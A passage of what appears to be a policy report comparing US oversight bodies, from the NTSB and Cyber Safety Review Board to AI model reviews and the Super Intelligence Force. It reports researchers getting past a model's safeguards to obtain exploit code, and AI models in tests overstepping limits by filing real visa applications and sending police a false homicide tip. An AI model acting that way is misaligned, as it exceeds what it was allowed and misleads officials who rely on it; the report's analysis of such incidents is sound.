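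The second part of the objection is stronger. Delay hurts companies that want to close a deal, so CFIUS can get concessions from them by withholding clearance. An AI board that had to approve systems before release would have the same advantage, but one that had to stop a system already running would not.

The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr between 2016 and 2018 without filing with CFIUS, and sold it in 2020 after CFIUS objected to the completed deal. In August 2020 President Trump, on CFIUS's recommendation, ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. ByteDance went to court, the government delayed enforcement, and ByteDance still owned the business in 2024, when Congress passed a separate law to force a sale.

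## Accident and cyber boards that investigate but cannot give orders

Unlike CFIUS and FSOC, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't order a company to change anything, but companies and regulators follow most of its recommendations. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) copied parts of the NTSB's method and lasted less than three years. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which federal agencies form during a serious cyber attack, divides up the government's response but gives no agency new powers.

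### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a single independent agency, not a multi-agency board. Congress founded it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Because the department also regulated transport, an accident investigation could expose the department's own mistakes, so Congress separated the NTSB from it in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes the lawmakers' reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The President nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them.

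By law, NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of wreckage and inspect company records. They can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence, and a federal court can enforce them.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. As it usually does, the NTSB invited organisations with technical knowledge, including Boeing, to join the investigation as "parties". Engineers from the parties work under an NTSB investigator to establish the facts, and the parties can propose conclusions. NTSB staff then write the analysis and the Board votes on it. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and they can't release information without permission. When a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters in June 2024, the NTSB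 cut off the company's access to information from the investigation.

The party system brings in people who know the aircraft better than the NTSB does, but their employers have a reason to steer blame away from themselves. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned, the RAND Corporation warned of this conflict of interest and urged the agency to use more independent experts.

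A right to records doesn't help if the records don't exist. The NTSB established that the plane had left the factory without four critical bolts, even though Boeing workers had opened the panel there without creating the required paperwork and the cockpit audio was missing. An AI board with a right to a company's logs would have the same problem if the company had kept none.

The NTSB finished its report in June 2025, almost 18 months after the accident. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and found that ineffective oversight by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed. If the NTSB were a multi-agency board, the FAA might have had a vote on the finding about its own oversight.

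### How many recommendations others adopt

The Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. *49 USC 1117*, reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the NTSB to report to Congress each year on how recipients responded. Some financial stability committees have similar "semi-hard" powers, under which recipients can refuse a recommendation but must explain why.

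The NTSB reports that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. In aviation the rate was 68%, with 17 acceptable and 8 unacceptable. Its *Safety Recommendations* web page, updated in August 2026, gives different totals for 2025, 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable, but a similar overall rate, 88%.

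These percentages leave out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. A regulator can therefore avoid formally refusing a recommendation by continuing to study it. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes hundreds of recommendations that went unresolved for years while federal agencies debated whether the safety benefits justified the costs. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The NTSB also decides itself whether a response is acceptable, and it may avoid recommending measures it knows a regulator will reject.

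Even so, the NTSB's record shows what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The regulator has the legal right to decide, but the NTSB has spent a year or more learning what went wrong, and officials who ignore its advice will have to answer for that if the same accident happens again. Companies often change their practices before the NTSB makes a formal recommendation, and it counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after one of its light rail vehicles hit the post at the end of a track, Philadelphia's transit authority cut the speed limit from 15 to 5 mph for vehicles approaching stations where the track ends. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the NTSB, since a company that has just had an accident has its own reasons to prevent another.

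The collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows the limits of the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) authority. In March the NTSB warned that a helicopter route passed too close to the path of landing aircraft and issued urgent recommendations, which the Secretary of Transportation acted on immediately. Its final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations. Six months later the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

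One of the 50 recommendations would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of others nearby. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision, as AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports. The House and Senate had passed competing bills but not reconciled them. Requiring new equipment is harder than restricting a helicopter route, which the Secretary could do immediately and at little cost, because the equipment is expensive and many more people can block it.

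### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 required the creation of the CSRB, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as a federal advisory body loosely modelled on the NTSB. It was much closer to a multi-agency board than the NTSB is, however. Its members were officials from DHS, the Defense and Justice Departments, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA, along with experts from companies such as Google and Verizon. They all had other jobs, and CISA managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk.

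The CSRB had no subpoena power, so it had to ask companies for evidence. DHS proposed *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have made the board permanent and given it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass it.

The executive order directed the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had used a software company's updates to get into nine federal agencies. The board never reviewed the attack. Craig Silverman reported for ProPublica in 2024 that it had reviewed a different problem instead, and that DHS defended the choice by saying others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Several agencies with seats on the board had failed to notice the attack, so they had an interest in what a review would find. That doesn't prove they avoided a review, but nobody outside the administration could make them conduct one.

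The board's first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that companies and governments use widely. Its second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, including teenagers, that had used fairly simple methods to break into large companies.

The third report, published in April 2024, was much more pointed. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen signing key to break into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had said publicly that the key probably leaked through a record of a computer crash. It later found no crash record containing the key, but corrected its statement only after the board repeatedly asked when it would.

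The board could not enforce its 25 recommendations, but Microsoft responded to them. In May 2024 it expanded its security programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the report identified. The board was not the only influence, since Microsoft had launched the programme in November 2023 and had disclosed a separate Russian intrusion in January 2024. Microsoft's response is still the best evidence that a board without legal power can influence a large technology company.

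Microsoft's rivals also had people on the board. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft review, and another member took her place. Recusal reduces a conflict of interest but also removes some of the expertise that industry members were invited to provide.

### Dismissal and attempts at revival

On the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The board had recently begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished the review.

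The next month a senior DHS official told senators that the department planned to reconstitute the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Four Democratic senators asked for its return in a May 2025 letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

After AI hacking incidents renewed interest in the idea, members of Congress introduced two bills for a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an independent board with five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and examine near misses, but would not assign legal fault. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds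 that the board would have to publish its findings.

The second bill, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* notes that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have conflict-of-interest rules. CISA helps respond to major attacks, so the board might have to criticise the agency it sits in, a problem Congress solved for the NTSB in 1974.

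### Who leads during a cyber attack

The CSRB reviewed attacks after they happened. The government has relied on the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, to settle in advance who leads each part of the response to an attack. President Obama issued it after several serious breaches, including the theft of security clearance records from the federal personnel office, according to Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response*.

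| Part of the response | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Investigating and pursuing the attacker | The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI |
| Helping victims protect and repair their systems | DHS, now through CISA |
| Gathering and sharing intelligence | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Keeping the victim's own operations going | The victim |

For a significant incident, these agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which the agency overseeing the affected industry can join. The group coordinates operations, while a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group handles policy. The President's cybersecurity coordinator chairs that committee, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

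Like an executive order, the directive cannot normally create new powers over companies, and it states that forming a group does not alter any agency's authority. Any order must therefore come from a member agency using a power it already holds.

The government's response to SolarWinds worked this way. In December 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the compromised software, using a power Congress had given DHS that did not cover private companies. Agencies formed another group a few months later, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The FBI obtained a court warrant to remove malicious files from hundreds of privately owned machines, and it would have needed that warrant even without the group.

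In *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the groups still helped by giving agencies a central place to discuss the attacks and work with companies. But officials told the auditors that sharing information was often slow and difficult, and that differences in how agencies kept data had limited the evidence.

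### Why the results differed

| | NTSB | CSRB | Cyber Unified Coordination Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Presidential directive |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, entry to sites and custody of wreckage | Voluntary cooperation | Whatever each member agency can obtain |
| Conflicts of interest | Full-time members, but companies help establish the facts | Members worked for agencies and companies with a stake in the findings | Agencies may have to judge their own failures |
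| Publication | Publishes its reports and reports yearly to Congress | Three public reports; its advice reached the President through DHS | No regular reports |
| Survival | Since 1967 | February 2022 to January 2025 | Agencies form a group for each incident and disband it afterwards |

The CSRB's legal basis made it easy to shut down. DHS could dismiss its members in a day, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025, so the agency isn't fully protected from the White House, but it kept working. The CSRB's legal basis doesn't explain why the administration dismissed its members. The dismissals covered every DHS advisory committee, so they are weak evidence that anyone wanted to punish the board for its Microsoft report or stop the Salt Typhoon review.

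The coordination groups also depend on a president's instruction, but the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used them. They have no permanent members to dismiss, and agencies need a way to divide the work during an attack.

The CSRB's lack of subpoena power mattered less in the Microsoft case than one might expect, but Microsoft was unusually easy to persuade. It sells a great deal of software to the government, and the hackers had read a cabinet member's email. A company with less to lose could have declined to answer, and the CSRB could not have compelled it to.

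The NTSB can also make recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. No American regulator has comparable authority over the security of cloud services. A company that rejected the CSRB's advice risked bad publicity and perhaps some government business. No regulator has the FAA's kind of authority over American AI developers either, so an AI board modelled on the NTSB would start with the same disadvantage as the CSRB.

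Three bodies are too few to separate the effects of most of their other differences. The NTSB has a statute, independence, full-time staff, subpoena power and a reputation built over almost 60 years. The CSRB had none of these, and any one of these differences could explain much of the NTSB's better record. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, does show that a statute isn't enough. Congress created it in 1990 on the NTSB's model, with independence and subpoena power, but it had no money to start work until 1998, and the Trump administration proposed closing it in its 2026 budget.

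## United States AI councils and model reviews before October 2026

Before October 2026, the US government set up several bodies to coordinate its work on AI, but none of them could give orders to AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

### Five bodies that advise, coordinate or study

The main verb in each body's founding document is a good guide to its power.

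The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dates from 2018, during President Trump's first term. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy, chartered the committee to "advise and assist" it on federal AI research. The committee published a national research plan in 2019 and an update in 2023. The White House made the committee permanent in January 2021, after Congress passed a law calling for an interagency AI committee. Under that law, the committee's role was only to "coordinate" the government's own programmes.

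President Biden's AI order of October 2023 created the White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI policy. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which removed the council's legal basis.

Biden's order also led to the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, which was to provide "advice, information, or recommendations" on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board issued voluntary guidance in November 2024. Two months later, its members lost their seats in the same mass dismissal that ended the Cyber Safety Review Board.

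The TRAINS Taskforce, founded in November 2024, brings together experts from several agencies to test AI models for national security risks. It works through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Evaluators from other agencies "may participate" in CAISI's tests through the task force, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The task force was still part of CAISI's plans in May 2026, when CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. But developers hand over their models voluntarily, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

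Congress created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee in the defence act for 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) makes the committee responsible for formulating a policy on highly advanced AI, analyzing where the technology is heading and developing a strategy for using it safely. The committee must meet at least every three months and report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its mandate expires at the end of 2027. All its named members come from the Defense Department. Its policy covers only that department's use of AI, so although a statute can protect a committee from a change of president, this one gives the committee no power over companies.

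### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release, according to reports relayed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had prompted the idea. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

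President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* compares it with an unsigned draft that gave the government 90 days to review a model. The final order allows up to 30 days, and developers could decline under either version. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be, so the group's lack of power was a deliberate choice.

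The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires them to consult the Commerce Department, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. It names no chair and sets no voting rule. Commentators often call the group NSA-led because the NSA's director decides which models are covered, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the classified test and the Treasury first for the arrangements with companies.

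A developer that takes part can help the government choose the "trusted partners" that get the model after the review, possibly well before its public release. The order states that this section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the group found that a model was dangerous, it could warn the developer and other agencies but could not use the order to block the release.

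The group met its 1 August deadline for designing the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House would not disclose the contents. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials showed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August, and that those present agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and doesn't clearly define that phrase. Officials were considering adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September.

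The government also hasn't published its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Early access is valuable because it lets a bank or software company find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers get a similar model.

### The instruction to CAISI

Days after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. They also said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which fits the theory that agencies compete for tasks.

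Earlier, in the spring, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. In August, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports and the removal of both Burns and his successor in *Letter to Commerce on CAISI*.

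### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including US residents and its own employees, access to either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

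The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration.

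Each side had an interest in its own version, and CAISI was the obvious body to settle the question. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But if CAISI could no longer publish its assessments, the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the government's testers had found.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The order lasted 18 days and the shutdown lasted 19, which is why sources give both figures.

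Anthropic got its models back by training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and by making promises to the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious ways around those safeguards quickly. Lutnick had therefore secured a temporary stop, a repair, and better access to information, three of the outcomes an AI board would want after an incident.

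### Whether Commerce had the legal power

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick's letter cited. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

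Neither fits the case well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power.

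Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access to a model might in effect transfer the technology, because a foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But in a similar case, the export rules don't count sharing object code, the form of a program that computers run, with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

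An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The Act exempts export decisions from much of the court review that agency decisions usually face, which makes them hard to challenge quickly. Anthropic had complied within hours of receiving the letter, so the order achieved its purpose despite the doubts about its legality.

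### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. According to Axios, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release it without approval.

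OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June. It gave 20 partners access, and Altman told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The restricted stage lasted about two weeks.

The White House offices had no power to block the release, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have refused their request under less pressure. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before the Anthropic order. But when it agreed to the limited launch, its main competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

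| Entry | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Export order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | NSA director for designation; the developer for everything else | Commerce Secretary | OpenAI |
| Legal source | Executive order | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations, though lawyers dispute the fit | None |
| Trigger | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Commerce's own judgement of the risk | Officials' concern about a model with "Mythos-like" capability |
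| Voting rule | None | None, since one official decides | None |
| Default | The developer releases the model | The models stay available until Commerce acts, then stay restricted until it relents | OpenAI releases the model |
| Penalty | None | Criminal charges | None stated, but Commerce could have sent another letter |
| Appeal | None in the order | A lawsuit on limited grounds | None needed, since OpenAI could refuse |

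### The department and the group

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, is the person best placed to say whether the group took part in the Anthropic decision. He told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review applications for export licences, but Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Some House members weren't convinced and asked, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), whether Commerce had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

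Kessler's testimony supports the view that the decisive act came from one department, Commerce, using a power it already had. Commerce was not among the three agencies leading the work under Executive Order 14409. Those agencies only had to consult it through its standards institute, and the order does not mention BIS.

However, the timing weakens the comparison. On 12 June the order was ten days old and the group had until August to design its process, so its absence from the decision is weak evidence of how it would perform once established. The order's text is better evidence, since it rules out any requirement for government approval. Even a completed framework might not have prevented the episode. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government, but Amazon's researchers brought the problem to light.

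Commerce clearly had formal authority, but the president's staff may have held part of the real authority. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his office had worked to ensure "alignment across the US Government", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

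The group can still benefit from a member agency's power to restrict models, though it has no such power itself. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. In a reply quoted by S&P Global, Kessler said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to ignore the June order's process now know this. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore risks a letter like Anthropic's. The threat lasts only as long as the Commerce Secretary is willing to act on it and the courts don't stop him.

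The power is also poorly suited to many AI incidents. It restricts foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. A company that could might keep serving its American customers. An export licence would have been an odd way to stop the Hugging Face attack, because no customer was using the model and the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

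### Secrecy and discretion

The administration has described its policy as collaboration. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". There are also good reasons for some secrecy. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials most.

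Discretion also lets officials act quickly. Lutnick acted three days after the models came out, while a formal rule might have taken months and would have required a definition of a dangerous model, which nobody yet had. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could still publish a more precise control once it has worked out the technical limits. Just Security notes that private letters have often come before public restrictions.

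De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details classified, but she objects that companies can't tell whether the rules apply to them. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods, so a company could work out its obligations without seeing the government's tests. She wants the same for AI, along with a time limit on reviews, written reasons, an appeal and yearly statistics. She argues that if a review runs out of time, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would give companies certainty, but a group that was short of staff or couldn't agree would let dangerous models through.

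Her encryption example answers most of the case for keeping the thresholds secret. It is a weaker answer to the argument about speed, because officials can't publish a threshold for a danger they have only just discovered. They could still explain their decision afterwards, as the government could have done once Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique.

Other critics come from different political directions. The free-market Cato Institute published Londoño's (2026) *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected to early reports that a planned working group would include only government and industry, without independent researchers or consumer groups. According to Fortune, smaller AI developers are also unhappy because the companies at the August meeting know thresholds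 that the smaller developers don't.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was defending a commercial product, though its proposal would also let the government block that product.

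Secrecy makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Some observers suspected that the export order was part of that dispute. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about capable models in general. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models, the companies' conduct or their standing with the administration.

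## The Super Intelligence Force, created in October 2026

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) run agencies that can investigate an AI company, cancel its contracts or monitor foreign attackers who target it. The Force itself has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By early December, it had made one public demand of AI companies and agreed on voluntary deadlines with six of them.

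### Leaders, charter and deadline

President Trump announced the Force on social media on 4 October. He had suggested an "AI Force" the month before, and confused people by comparing it to the Space Force, a branch of the military. The new name follows a 29 September executive order that requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump's post gave no timeline or indication of the group's authority.

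Four officials lead the Force. They divided up the work at its first meeting on 15 October, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Leader | Government post | Work on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the White House Accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |
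| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of Defense for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |

Ferguson's agency has powers that match his committee's work, but Kupor's agency, the Office of Personnel Management, runs the federal workforce and has no authority over power grids or water systems.

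Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so Wiles receives the findings of a body she sits on. Former Trump AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

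Most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from press accounts. According to Hindustan Times, the Force must report to the President on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to the Wall Street Journal account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Force is also supposed to recommend better ways for agencies to respond to incidents, but only within their existing powers. Clayton described a slightly wider job, telling the Journal that the group would review current law and explore what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

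The Force has 120 days to report. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on 1 February. CNA reports that the White House, in its summary of the meeting, described the group itself as established for 120 days. If that wording is exact, the Force will expire when its report is due unless Trump extends it.

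At the same meeting, the Force commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said that Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably this one. Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

### The visa applications and the police tip

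The Force made its first public demand before it had met or adopted a charter. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that during tests its models had taken several actions that nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the best-known case. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

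In July, a model in another test had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to report incidents immediately would have saved a few days at most. Finding the tip sooner would have required better monitoring of the tests.

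The Force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm was a national security duty. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Clayton demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone affected, and the Force said it expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

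Some outlets presented this as a new legal requirement. UA.News, for example, ran the headline *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, though its article notes that nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or punish a refusal. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a "rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. News accounts of the demand cite no statute, and the charter's agenda suggests that no general one exists, since the Force is to examine whether labs *should* have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches.

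The case also can't show whether the demand works, because Anthropic had reported the visa applications to the government before the Force issued its warning. Better evidence would be a company telling the Force about something embarrassing that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

A day after the Force's first meeting, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to such incidents, which is voluntary too.

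### The White House Accord and its deadlines

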